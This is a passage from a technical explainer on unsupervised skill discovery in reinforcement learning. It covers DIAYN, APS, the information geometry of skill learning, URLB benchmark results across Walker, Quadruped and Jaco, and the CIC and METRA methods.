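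Limiting the discriminator's input can produce more useful skills. Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the position of Ant's centre of mass. Sixteen poses in one spot would then be indistinguishable and earn nothing, so the agent has to travel. This improved Ant's performance on a later task of visiting several waypoints in order. The maximum reward is the same as before, but the experimenter has now chosen which differences count, with that kind of task in mind.

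### Two ways to write the same quantity

DIAYN starts from mutual information written as $H(z) - H(z|s)$, and APS starts from the equivalent form $H(s) - H(s|z)$. The main text of URLB attributes these forms to the wrong methods, but the reward formulas that Laskin and colleagues list there match the pairing given here.

In DIAYN, $H(z)$ is constant because the skills are always equally likely. The agent can therefore gain reward only by reducing $H(z|s)$, the uncertainty about which skill is running, and it gains no more once that uncertainty reaches zero. In the form used by APS, the agent can change both terms. It can raise $H(s)$ by visiting a wider range of states and lower $H(s|z)$ by making each skill more predictable.

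Since the two forms are equal, APS's form can't by itself increase the reward for exploration. In the four-room house, skills that each used two rooms scored no higher than skills that each stayed in one, because they raised both $H(s)$ and $H(s|z)$ by 1 bit. With 16 skills, exact mutual information can't exceed 4 bits in either form.

The practical difference comes from the approximations. APS estimates $H(s)$ from the distances between encoded states, so if an agent doubles the distance between every pair of states it visits, that part of its reward rises by $\log 2$ for each neighbour in the sum. DIAYN's reward would hardly change if the skills were already recognisable. APS therefore gives the agent an incentive to keep moving outwards that the exact quantity doesn't.

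Dave and Rueckert write in *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* that methods of this kind often fail by producing either static skills or skills that cover many states but are indistinguishable. Later competence-based methods such as Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) and METRA changed the objective.

### Policies as points in a shape

Approximations aside, one can ask what an agent would learn if it maximised mutual information perfectly. In their 2021 paper on information geometry, Eysenbach and colleagues answered this for environments with a finite number of states, $|S|$. They represented each policy $\pi$ by its state occupancy, with later steps counting for less:

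$$\rho^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

With three states, this is a list of three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. Not every point is possible, because the environment may not let the agent spend its time that way. But if two points are possible, so is every point on the line between them, since the agent could toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two policies. The possible points therefore fill a solid shape with flat sides and corners, called a polytope.

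If a task's reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to the average reward weighted by the policy's occupancy, $\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\,r(s)$. This is linear in the occupancy, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. So every task has a best policy at some corner, and each corner is best for at least one task. An agent with one skill for each corner could do any such task optimally by choosing the right skill.

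To see which corners an agent learns, it helps to measure how far one occupancy is from another. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero when the two are the same. Mutual information equals the average divergence of the skills from their own average occupancy. An agent that maximises it, and can choose freely how many skills to have and how often to use each, therefore puts all its weight on the policies farthest from that average. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that these policies lie at corners, so each learned skill is the best possible for some reward.

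Being optimal for some reward is not strong evidence of surplus skills, because that is easy to achieve. A skill that spends all its time in states no other skill visits is optimal for a reward of 1 in exactly those states. Holding a pose on the floor can be optimal in this sense, whether or not the wider pool of tasks includes one that rewards it.

The number of distinct skills is also limited, because all of them must lie at the same divergence from the average occupancy. That average has $|S|-1$ free numbers and the shared divergence is one more, so there are $|S|$ unknowns. Each skill adds one equation, so $|S|$ skills fix both the average and the divergence, and another corner could lie at that divergence only by coincidence. Barring such coincidences, the agent learns at most $|S|$ distinct skills, and any further skill vectors produce duplicates.

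The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A five-by-five grid with five actions could have up to about $3 \times 10^{17}$ corners, but the agent can learn no more than 25 skills. The actual number of corners may be far smaller, and in some environments the agent learns them all. In the four-room house, if the agent can stay in any room indefinitely and the time it spends getting there is negligible, the only corners are the four rooms, and four skills cover them. In general, though, the agent misses some optimal policies however many skills the experimenter allows.

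### An example with three rooms

Eysenbach and colleagues drew a three-state environment in which the ideal agent learns only two skills. A simple case with made-up numbers shows how that can happen. There are three rooms, and at each step the agent presses one of three buttons, which determines its chances of landing in each room. Ignoring the starting room and any discounting, the occupancies are:

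| What the agent does | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses button 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always presses button 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always presses button 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tosses a coin between buttons 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The first three rows are the corners of the polytope. Button 1 is best for a reward in room A, button 2 for room B, and button 3 for room C. Button 3 takes the agent to room C with probability 0.2, while each of the other buttons does so with probability only 0.1.

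Suppose the agent has a skill for button 1 and another for button 2, and uses them equally often. Their average is the last row. The divergence of button 1 from it is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.45) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.1) = 0.9$ bits, and button 2 gives the same. The divergence of button 3 is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.06 \text{ bits}.$$

Button 3 is far too close to the average to be worth adding as a skill. If the agent added it and used all three skills equally often, the mutual information would fall from 0.9 bits to about 0.61. Even with a hundred skills, the agent would still do best to divide them between buttons 1 and 2.

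Suppose instead that the test set contains only the task of being in room A, the wider pool contains a task for each room, and the agent gets just enough practice to try its skills. It needs the skill for button 1. The skill for button 2 is surplus, because it is useless on the test but excellent for room B. On the task for room C, the agent's best skill earns half of the possible reward. This agent has more than its test requires but less than the wider pool requires. An agent can therefore have a surplus on a short list of tasks and still be unable to do others, so finding a surplus doesn't show that it is prepared for tasks in general.

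The example also suggests that the objective favours behaviour that keeps the agent in a few states. Buttons 1 and 2 keep it mostly in one room, while button 3 scatters it. A walker can hold a pose, but running takes it through a whole cycle of states, so some gaits might be at a disadvantage against poses even under perfect optimisation. The theorem doesn't settle whether they are, because that depends on where the walker's gaits lie relative to its other behaviour.

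The theory leaves out several features of a real DIAYN agent. It gives every skill its own parameters, whereas real skills share a network that may be unable to produce some policies. DIAYN also fixes the number of skills, so its objective can reach its maximum before the skills reach the corners of the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues had shown that two skills on a grid reach the maximum of $\ln 2$ if one wanders over the top half and the other over the bottom half. Neither skill is a corner of the polytope, because each wanders through half the grid.

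### The best place to start from

Although the skills themselves may be inadequate, their average occupancy can be a useful starting point for learning a new task. By pushing the skills as far as possible from their average, the agent also finds the average whose distance to the farthest policy is smallest, just as a fire station can be placed to minimize the distance to the most remote house.

This is the basis of the main theorem in the 2021 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues. Let $\rho$ be the starting occupancy, $r$ a reward that an adversary chooses after seeing it, $\rho^*$ the occupancy after adaptation, and $\rho^+$ the best possible occupancy for that reward. Then

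$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Big(\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; D(\rho^*\|\rho)\Big) \;=\; \max_{p(z)} I(s;z).$$

The expression in brackets is the return that the agent still misses after adapting, plus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The theorem shows that the starting point with the smallest worst-case total is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

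In the three-room example, the best start is the coin toss between buttons 1 and 2, with a worst-case loss of 0.9 bits (0.62 nats in the theorem's natural logarithms). Starting from button 3 would raise the loss to about 0.95 bits. If the agent started from button 1, which never visits room B, the divergence from that policy to button 2 would be infinite, and an adversary could make the loss arbitrarily large by putting a huge reward in B.

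The weak point is the model of adaptation. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that it amounts to one step of a procedure that adjusts the state occupancy directly. The step is exact and leaves out how the agent gathers data, estimates its occupancy or finds the network weights that would produce the new one. A walker can't directly set itself to spend 30 per cent more of its time upright, because it first has to discover which joint forces would achieve that, which is most of the difficulty of learning to stand. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore called their model idealised and somewhat unrealistic.

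The worst case may also be a poor guide to ordinary tasks. An adversary can reward any combination of states, while people tend to give simulated walkers tasks like walking and running. An initialization chosen for the worst-case reward could be worse for those tasks than one that favours upright movement.

### Starting from one of the skills

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, objected that agents don't normally start from the average. Most practical methods pick one of the learned skills and train it further. The relevant distance is then from the task's best policy to the nearest skill, and the worst-case cost is

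$$\max_r\,\min_z\, D\big(\rho_z\,\|\,\rho_r\big),$$

where $\rho_z$ is the occupancy of skill $z$ and $\rho_r$ is the best occupancy for reward $r$.

In the three-room example, the tasks for rooms A and B require no adaptation, because the agent already has the right skills. For room C, the coin toss is only about 0.05 bits from button 3 on this measure, but each of the two skills is about 0.95 bits away. The missing policy is close to the average of the skills but far from any skill the agent could start from.

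Yang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that no extra corners fall on the circle by coincidence. In their example, five corners lie on the circle and the agent needs only three. One set of three is well spread out, while another includes two skills with nearly the same occupancy. Both sets have the maximum mutual information, so an agent can score perfectly on the objective and still learn two nearly identical skills.

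To tell such sets apart, they proposed measuring, for each skill, how much information the state gives about whether that skill is running, and then taking the lowest value. Raising this value lowers an upper limit on the worst-case cost if there are many states and the tasks' best policies are far from the average. This is a reason to prefer separate skills but not a guarantee for any particular task. It also doesn't help with policies like button 3, which lie inside the circle.

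To reach those, Yang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. If we think of an occupancy as piles of sand in different states, this distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into another, counting both how much sand moves and how far. In their algorithm, PWSEP, the agent learns skills one at a time, making each new skill as far as possible from every mixture of the earlier ones.

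Suppose each pair of rooms is one unit apart and the agent has already learned button 1. Button 2 is 0.9 away from button 1 and button 3 is only 0.5 away, so the agent learns button 2 next. Every mixture of buttons 1 and 2 puts the agent in room C 0.1 of the time. Button 3 puts it there 0.2 of the time, so button 3 is 0.1 away from the nearest mixture. Because that distance is greater than zero, the agent learns button 3 as well. Every possible policy is then a mixture of its skills, so it has nothing left to learn. Unlike an agent that has made 16 skills recognisable, this agent stops only when it has a best policy for every reward.

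Yang and colleagues proved that PWSEP finds every corner in as many rounds as there are corners. This shows that the objective is right, but complete coverage could be impractical because even a small grid may have up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ corners. The method also needs a distance between states, and they acknowledge that choosing one may require strong prior knowledge. For a walker, the choice would determine whether a new pose or a new gait counts as farther away.

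### Collecting data instead of skills

An agent can also prepare for every reward by learning how the environment works and choosing a policy later. Theorists call this the reward-free setting. As Eysenbach and colleagues note in the 2021 paper, these algorithms aim to gather broad enough data, whereas skill learning aims at a good set of behaviours. In the three-room example, the agent would press each button many times and record where it landed. It could then calculate the best button for any reward, including button 3 for room C.

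A short calculation shows what such data can guarantee in a finite environment. Suppose that, for every state and action, the agent's estimated chances of the next state are off by at most $\delta$ in total, meaning that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability is in the wrong place. Then any policy's estimated occupancy is off by at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that looks best on the estimates falls short of the true best average reward by no more than

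$$\frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The limit holds for every reward at once, which no set of skills learned from mutual information can guarantee in general. However, with $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the shortfall below 0.1 requires $\delta$ to be as small as about 0.0005 for every action in every state. That is feasible for three rooms, but a walker's continuous states can't be tabulated in this way.

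Broad data also doesn't guarantee that an agent has already learned the skill a later task needs. Eysenbach and colleagues considered an agent that learns a separate policy for each state-action pair, with a reward only for taking that action in that state. In an environment with three states and two actions, none of these policies was optimal for a task that rewarded states 1 and 2 equally. The best plan was to stay in whichever of those two states the agent was already in, but every learned policy headed for one particular transition and repeated it. An agent that had kept its data and used it to learn a new policy for the new reward would have found the better plan.

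## How the three families compared on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

In 2021, URLB tested whether learning distinguishable skills prepares an agent for ordinary tasks better than broad exploration does. On average, agents pretrained with a competence-based method (DIAYN, SMM or APS) did worse than agents pretrained with knowledge-based or data-based rewards.

Laskin and colleagues tested the algorithms available in 2021, and later competence-based methods scored higher on the same tasks. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues were among those who took up the version with camera images, and in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* they thought it still unclear whether pretraining made agents generalise better. The 2021 results are still worth examining closely, because the individual scores are less one-sided than the averages.

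### Eight methods under one procedure

Before URLB, researchers had tested intrinsic rewards with different learning algorithms. ICM's inventors used PPO and APT's used SAC, so a gap between their scores could have come from the reward or the algorithm. Laskin and colleagues used the same actor-critic algorithm, DDPG, for all eight methods, with a variant called DrQ-v2 for agents that learned from images. They tuned the settings specific to each method.

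Besides the walker and the Jaco arm, the benchmark has Quadruped, a four-legged body that moves in three dimensions and has to stand, walk, jump and run. Episodes last 1,000 steps whatever the agent does, so two million steps of pretraining make 2,000 episodes and the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning make 100.

Each method went through this procedure with four lengths of pretraining, on twelve tasks, from ten random starting points (seeds), once with exact states as input and once with images, for a total of 7,680 fine-tuning runs. Several seeds are needed because two runs of the same method can reach very different scores. The ± figures below are standard errors over the ten seeds.

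To compare tasks with different scales, Laskin and colleagues divided each return by that of an agent trained from scratch on the task for two million steps. If that agent earns 800 and a pretrained one earns 400 after fine-tuning, the normalised score is 50 per cent. They would have counted the benchmark as solved at nearly 100 per cent. They also compared the pretrained agents with one that started from random network weights and trained on the task for the same 100,000 steps.

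### The averages

No method came close to solving the benchmark. The best reached normalised scores of 40 to 70 per cent.

When agents learned from states, random starting weights were competitive with most kinds of pretraining. Pretraining helped more when agents learned from images. A walker without pretraining scored 899 for standing when it learned from states and 212 when it learned from images, whereas one pretrained with Disagreement on images scored 552. Laskin and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit of pretraining from images comes from learning a good encoder. This benefit has little to do with skills, since an encoder can be useful to an agent that has no reliable behaviour.

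Competence-based methods had the lowest average of the three families. In a summary of the work a few months later, Laskin and Yarats named the leading methods as APT and ProtoRL, which are data-based, and RND, which is knowledge-based.

Laskin and colleagues plotted the normalised score against the number of pretraining steps for each combination of family, body and input type. In nine of the 18 curves, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the agent worse. This finding surprised them most, and they called it potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, because an agent that can practise without task rewards ought to gain from more practice.

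It also complicates the conclusion about competence-based methods, which is based mainly on agents pretrained for two million steps. The scores for individual tasks show how much the length of pretraining matters.

### The arm that got worse with practice

Two of Jaco's four tasks show the decline clearly. Agents here learn from states, and the scores are average returns after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining method | Top left, 100,000 pretraining steps | Top left, 2 million | Top right, 100,000 pretraining steps | Top right, 2 million |
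|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 116 | 94 | 94 |
| ICM (knowledge) | 152 | 119 | 159 | 137 |
| Disagreement (knowledge) | 143 | 117 | 159 | 140 |
| RND (knowledge) | 141 | 111 | 168 | 140 |
| APT (data) | 136 | 112 | 175 | 136 |
| ProtoRL (data) | 110 | 124 | 116 | 135 |
| SMM (competence) | 33 | 50 | 47 | 37 |
| DIAYN (competence) | 26 | 11 | 59 | 19 |
| APS (competence) | 153 | 65 | 186 | 81 |

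After 100,000 steps of pretraining, APS had the highest score on both tasks. After two million steps, both scores had fallen by more than half, to below those of an arm with no pretraining. The fall on the top-left task, from 153 ± 13 to 65 ± 10, is far too large to be noise. APS's early lead on that task is less certain, because ICM was one point behind and the arm with no pretraining scored 116 ± 22. On the top-right task, APS had a clear early advantage over no pretraining, at 186 ± 7 against 94 ± 18.

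Scores also fell for methods that are not competence-based. All three knowledge-based methods and APT lost between 12 and 22 per cent on these tasks, and on the top-left task they ended up scoring about the same as an agent without pretraining. Only ProtoRL improved on both tasks. APS and DIAYN lost much more, even though after 100,000 steps of pretraining DIAYN's arm already scored far below one without pretraining. DIAYN's pretraining therefore seems to have been harmful on this body from early on.

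After 100,000 steps of practice on the reaching task it is tested on, the arm pretrained with DIAYN scores only 11. An arm that starts with random weights scores ten times as much after the same practice, so DIAYN's pretraining gave the arm a poor starting point for learning to reach.

### The body on which competence led

On Quadruped, by contrast, APS had the highest mean score on all four tasks after 100,000 steps of pretraining from states, and the margin was wide on most of them.

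| Quadruped task | No pretraining | APS, 100,000 steps | RND, 100,000 steps | RND, 2 million steps | ICM, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 236 | 589 | 383 | 590 | 205 |
| Run | 157 | 420 | 203 | 462 | 133 |
| Stand | 392 | 662 | 446 | 804 | 329 |
| Walk | 229 | 664 | 229 | 826 | 143 |

On walking, APS scored nearly three times as much as an agent with no pretraining. The next-best method, Disagreement, scored 265. RND had gained nothing on that task after 100,000 steps. It needed up to two million steps to beat APS's early score on walking, and on jumping it only matched APS's early score.

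In Laskin and colleagues' table, APS had the highest mean on eight of the twelve tasks across the three bodies after the shortest pretraining. This contradicts their statement that no competence-based method had the best mean score on any URLB task.

APS stayed roughly steady on Quadruped, whereas it collapsed on Jaco. After two million steps it scored 538 on jumping, slightly below its early score, and 465 on running and 714 on standing, both slightly above. RND and Disagreement improved much more over the same period, and Disagreement reached 840 on standing. ICM, from the same family as those two, fell below an untrained agent on every Quadruped task.

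How well competence-based pretraining compares with the other families depends on how long it lasts. On Jaco, longer pretraining took APS from among the best methods to well below an arm with no pretraining. On Quadruped, APS learned quickly and then levelled off while two other methods kept improving. If reward-free practice had to be limited, as on a physical robot, the comparison after shorter pretraining would be more relevant, and APS would look like a good choice. URLB does not penalize methods for using more of this practice, which favours those that improve slowly.

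However, the competence family's early success came from APS alone. After 100,000 steps, DIAYN did worse than no pretraining on ten of the twelve tasks, and SMM did worse on nine. The competence family still had the highest average of the three families on three of Quadruped's four tasks, but only because APS scored so highly. On walking, for example, APS scored 664 and the other two methods scored 227 and 193, for an average of 361.

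APS shares its exploration term with APT, which scored only 173 on Quadruped walking after the same pretraining, so spreading out across states can't be the whole reason for APS's success. Something in the skill part of APS probably helped, either by making the behaviour more orderly or by giving the agent several behaviours to choose from when it was given the task. The two methods also encode states differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skills.

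### What images did to the ranking

With images as input, APS lost its early advantage. On Quadruped walking it scored 161 ± 27 after 100,000 steps of pretraining, close to an untrained agent's 151 ± 31. On Jaco it scored almost nothing, no matter how long it had pretrained.

DIAYN did better from images than its reputation suggests. After two million steps, it came third of the eight methods on each of the four Quadruped tasks, behind RND and ICM. On standing, it scored 426, while the two data-based methods scored 290 and 243. It also beat APT on all four Walker tasks, although Laskin and colleagues named APT as one of the two leading methods when agents learned from states. On flipping, for example, DIAYN scored 114 and APT scored 28.

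Differences within a family were often as large as differences between families. It is also hard to say which method was best. Laskin and colleagues named ICM as the best method from images, but after full pretraining Disagreement had the highest mean on all four Walker tasks and RND had the highest on all four Quadruped tasks. An average over three competence-based methods only shows how those three did under particular conditions, so it is weak evidence about rewarding competence in general, particularly as a slightly different classification could put SMM or APS in the data-based family.

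### Why did the competence-based agents trail?

Laskin and colleagues offered an explanation in an appendix. Researchers give these methods few skills so that the discriminator stays accurate. In URLB, DIAYN had 16 separate skills, while SMM's skill vector had four numbers and APS's had ten. The bodies can produce far more behaviours in 1,000 steps than these skills can cover, and the few that become skills are probably those that a discriminator recognises most easily. Laskin and colleagues suspected that these were different ways of lying on the ground.

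They presented this as a hypothesis and did not test it in the benchmark. It fits DIAYN's walker well, because a pose is easier to recognise than a gait. Another of URLB's settings may have added to the problem. Its DIAYN agent drew a new skill every 50 steps, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues let each skill run for a whole episode. A walker can settle into a pose in 50 steps, but it won't travel far.

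The explanation fits Jaco less well, because a fixed arm can't fall over, yet competence-based methods did worst on Jaco. It can be stretched to cover Jaco, since an arm holding 16 different rigid positions is as recognisable as a walker lying in 16 different ways. Even then, the size of the skill space can't account for APS's decline. APS's skill vector had ten numbers both after 100,000 steps and after two million, and a constant limit might explain why an agent stops improving, but not why it loses half its score.

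Laskin and colleagues thought that part of the decline might come from the fine-tuning method, which continues training from the pretrained weights. The critic, for instance, has been trained for up to two million steps to predict intrinsic reward, and then has to learn to predict a different reward. They expected better fine-tuning methods to help, especially for agents with a skill input, but did not investigate any.

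### The Hopper test

The other half of the explanation, about fixed-length episodes, was tested, however. Eysenbach and colleagues had developed DIAYN partly on bodies from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments in which an episode can end as soon as the body loses its balance. URLB uses the DeepMind Control Suite, where the episode continues after the body falls. *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined how much this difference mattered, using Hopper, the one-legged body.

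Three agents trained in each version. One learned from DIAYN's reward, one from ICM's, and the third, a control, received a reward of 1 at every step regardless of what it did. The hopping reward was used only to score them.

A constant reward looks useless, and with fixed episodes it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hopper that earns 1 at every step can expect a return of about 100, whether it is upright or flat on its back. No behaviour earns more than any other, so the agent has nothing to learn. If a fall ends the episode, however, a hopper that will fall in ten steps can expect only

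$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{9} \approx 9.6,$$

while one that stays up can still expect about 100. The constant reward has turned into a reward for balance.

In the Gym version, the control scored highest, followed by DIAYN and then ICM. In the DeepMind version, the control and DIAYN both scored close to zero, and only ICM earned a noticeable score. DIAYN's advantage over ICM had therefore depended on a rule the designer had written into the environment, and the control, whose reward had nothing to do with skills, had exploited that rule more successfully.

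This weakens the early evidence that DIAYN teaches useful skills unaided. Hopper's balance, at least, probably came largely from the rule about falling. The test doesn't show that the skills were all alike, because the control could reach its high score with a single way of staying upright, and a hopper can collect about 1,000 points in Gym without hopping. The test also doesn't show that curiosity teaches hopping, because the best score among the three agents in the DeepMind version was about 3, while URLB's walkers score more than 900 for standing in the same suite.

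Laskin, Liu and colleagues blamed earlier methods' approximations of mutual information, not the objective itself. Their own method, CIC, outscored every method in the original benchmark.

### An earlier comparison with the opposite result

Eight years before URLB, an experiment on a simulated arm ranked competence-based signals first and knowledge-based signals last. In *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013) gave a two-jointed arm eight objects to reach for. Two were easy, and a simple learner could master either in fewer than 2,000 attempts. Two were difficult and took more than 20,000. The other four were out of reach. An efficient learner would ignore the unreachable objects and divide its practice among the rest according to how much it still had to learn.

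The arm had a separate small controller for each object, and each controller received a reward of 1 for touching its object. Before each attempt, a selector chose which controller would practise. Only the selector received the intrinsic reward, so that reward determined what the arm practised. The controllers learned how to move the arm from the ordinary reward for touching.

The knowledge-based version rewarded the selector for errors in predicting the arm's next position, much as ICM does. The competence-based versions instead predicted whether the arm would reach its target. In the most successful of these, the predictor saw only which object the selector had chosen, and made a single forecast $P$ of success at the start. The selector then earned $1 - P$ if the arm touched the object and nothing if it missed. If the arm's true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

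$$p\,(1 - P).$$

For an object out of reach, $p$ is 0 and so is the reward. When the arm has begun to succeed, say with $p$ at 0.5 while the predictor still predicts 0.2, the average reward is 0.4 and the selector keeps choosing that object. Once the arm succeeds every time and the predictor has learned to predict this, the reward returns to 0 and the selector moves on.

Santucci and colleagues ran each version 180 times, for up to 400,000 attempts per run, and measured how many attempts the arm needed to average 95 per cent success over the four reachable objects. With the signal just described, it needed about 130,000. The knowledge-based arm never reached 95 per cent and finished at 91 per cent. An arm that chose its targets at random finished at 93 per cent.

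The gap between 91 and 93 is small, but the knowledge-based signal should have done better than random choice. It didn't because the arm's movements can be surprising even when it reaches for an object it can never touch, so the selector kept choosing unreachable objects. With random choice, half of all attempts also go to these objects.

Two of the competence-based signals also failed to reach 95 per cent, because their predictors were too slow to register that the arm had mastered the easy objects, so it kept practising them. Santucci and colleagues also tried rewarding the improvement in each predictor instead of its error, which is closer to Oudeyer and Kaplan's idea of progress. This fixed the problem with the two slow predictors, but progress signals were noisier overall, and the best of them was slower than the best error signal. The knowledge-based signal did worst of the progress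 signals. Signals worked better the more closely they followed the arm's real ability.

This doesn't contradict URLB, because the two experiments were very different. For the arm, competence meant success at goals the experimenters had listed in advance, while in URLB it meant learning distinguishable skills. The arm was also tested on the goals it had practised, whereas URLB's agents first met their tasks after pretraining. URLB's knowledge-based agents also had 100,000 steps of fine-tuning in which to turn their exploration into a skill. In earlier work, Santucci and colleagues had found that an agent trained directly on a knowledge-based reward kept exploring without learning any skill.

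Together, the two comparisons suggest that a competence reward works well for dividing practice among goals when somebody supplies the goals. Such a reward could easily produce surplus skills. If a later test used only one of the four reachable objects and allowed too little practice to relearn the rest, the arm would have three surplus skills, because the experimenters had put those objects on the list. After mastering all four, the arm could get no more reward, and it chose its targets almost at random without inventing a fifth.

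### What a URLB score leaves open

APS's score on Jaco fell from 153 after 100,000 steps of pretraining to 65 after two million. This decline is hard to interpret because URLB tests an agent only on the four tasks for its body, so the scores can't show whether it gained skills those tasks don't need. Longer pretraining may have destroyed skills, including an earlier ability to move the arm towards the corners. Or it may have produced surplus skills, teaching the arm many other movements, none of them a good starting point for the four targets.

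Fine-tuning makes the problem worse for agents with a skill input. They choose one skill during the first 4,000 steps on the new task and train from there, so DIAYN's other 15 skills can affect the score only through the shared network. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the APS arm's skills without fine-tuning, at 100,000 steps and at two million, and recording which of a large set of targets it reaches reliably. The targets would have to include many places besides the four corners.

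## Whether later competence methods changed the result

As a group, competence-based methods came last on URLB in 2021, but a competence-based method ranked first in 2022. Its reward contained no term for skills, so either skills or exploration could explain the result. Later methods rewarded skills that moved the agent far from its starting point. They give better evidence that agents learn skills beyond what the test tasks need, although most of those skills are ways of moving around.

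### Contrastive Intrinsic Control

Laskin, Liu and colleagues presented the winning method, CIC, together with their Hopper test. They kept mutual information as the objective and changed how the agent estimates it. They argued that DIAYN's form, $H(z) - H(z|s)$, guarantees varied skill vectors but not varied behaviour. They also argued that the discriminators in earlier methods could handle only small skill spaces. The largest continuous skill vector, used in APS, had ten numbers. If an agent can behave in more ways than it has skills, one skill has to stand for several behaviours, and selecting that skill no longer has a predictable result.

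CIC's skill vector $z$ has 64 numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the mutual information between $z$ and a transition $\tau = (s, s')$, a pair of consecutive states, written as $H(\tau) - H(\tau|z)$. APS uses the same form with single states instead of transitions.

With 64 continuous numbers there is no list of skills for a discriminator to choose from, so CIC uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match pairs. The algorithm takes a batch of $N$ past transitions, along with the skill vector that was active in each. One network turns every transition into an embedding (a list of numbers), and another does the same for every skill vector. Training then raises the similarity between each skill and its own transition, relative to the other transitions in the batch. For skill $z_i$ it maximises

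$$\log \frac{\exp\big(c(\tau_i,z_i)/T\big)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(c(\tau_j,z_i)/T\big)},$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and $T$ is a constant. The value is 0 if the networks can't tell the right transition from the others, and it can never exceed $\ln N$. A batch of 1,024 would allow up to 6.9 nats, compared with 2.77 for DIAYN's 16 skills.

The intrinsic reward comes from the other half of the objective, $H(\tau)$. CIC estimates this entropy by applying APT's nearest-neighbour reward to transition embeddings. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for unusual transitions, and the contrastive training determines which transitions count as unusual.

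Laskin, Liu and colleagues tested CIC on URLB with exact states as input and two million steps of pretraining. They ran ten seeds on each of the twelve tasks and compared interquartile means, averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of runs. CIC scored 79 per cent higher than APS, the best earlier competence-based method, and 18 per cent higher than ProtoRL, the best earlier method of any family. Both gains are relative, so an 18 per cent gain on a normalised score of 0.60 would give about 0.71.

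CIC thus reversed the 2021 ranking after long pretraining, where earlier competence-based methods had done poorly. Its inventors didn't test it on images. Like every URLB score, the result applies only to the tasks in the benchmark.

### The best version had no skill term in its reward

The reward above uses only the entropy, which is one of the two terms in mutual information. Laskin, Liu and colleagues also tried rewards that added a second term, and compared them on the eight Walker and Quadruped tasks with five seeds each. The table gives normalised scores after fine-tuning.

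| What the reward adds to the entropy term | Walker | Quadruped | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The discriminator's uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| The similarity between transition and skill | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The discriminator's score for the transition | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| APS, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Adding the discriminator's score, which would bring the reward closest to mutual information, lowered the mean score from 0.80 to 0.62. Almost all of that drop came from Quadruped. On Walker, the scores of 0.82 ± 0.02 and 0.79 ± 0.04 are too close to tell apart.

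One can interpret this result as evidence for the value of diverse data. The winning reward has the same form as the reward in APT, a data-based method. It contains no $z$, so the agent gets no direct reward for making its skills distinguishable or for repeating a skill consistently. If methods were classified by their rewards alone, CIC would belong to the data-based family, and its lead over ProtoRL would be a lead within that family.

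The case for competence training in CIC rests on how it shapes the agent's embedding. When Laskin, Liu and colleagues switched off the contrastive training and kept the entropy reward, the agent's behaviour collapsed, and it earned almost nothing on Quadruped's standing task before fine-tuning. Its behaviour also collapsed when they kept the contrastive training but used only the discriminator's score as the reward. Without fine-tuning, CIC did best with a skill vector of 64 numbers, and with fewer than ten it did no better than methods like DIAYN. If the skills had no influence on what the agent learned, the size of the vector should have made little difference. Laskin, Liu and colleagues suggest that contrastive training groups similar behaviours together, so that an agent can spread out its embeddings only by behaving in new ways.

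The collapse is weaker evidence for skills than it looks, because it comes from three seeds on one task, and the experiment removed the embedding's training altogether instead of training it without skills. It shows that the embedding needs training, but not that the training has to involve skills. The comparison with APT is a closer test, since APT has a similar reward and no skills, and CIC outscored it across the benchmark. On balance, skills seem to have helped CIC learn a representation. This differs from their role in the argument for surplus skills, where the agent learns extra skills because it earns reward for them.

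It isn't clear how many reliable skills CIC produced. Laskin, Liu and colleagues describe most of them as chaotic, and think the exploratory behaviour would probably break a real robot. They could isolate balancing, walking and flipping by fixing particular skill vectors, but URLB tests its bodies on standing and walking, and the walker on flipping, so that benchmark's tasks would need these skills. Their pictures also show the Jaco arm nudging a brick. None of Jaco's four reaching tasks requires this, so it may be a surplus skill, although the pictures don't show whether the arm could repeat it.

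### Paying for distance

Laskin, Liu and colleagues had blamed the estimates of mutual information, but Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, blamed mutual information itself. It depends on whether an observer can tell skills apart, not on how different they are, so the corner skills on the five-by-five grid scored no higher than skills that moved the agent a single square.

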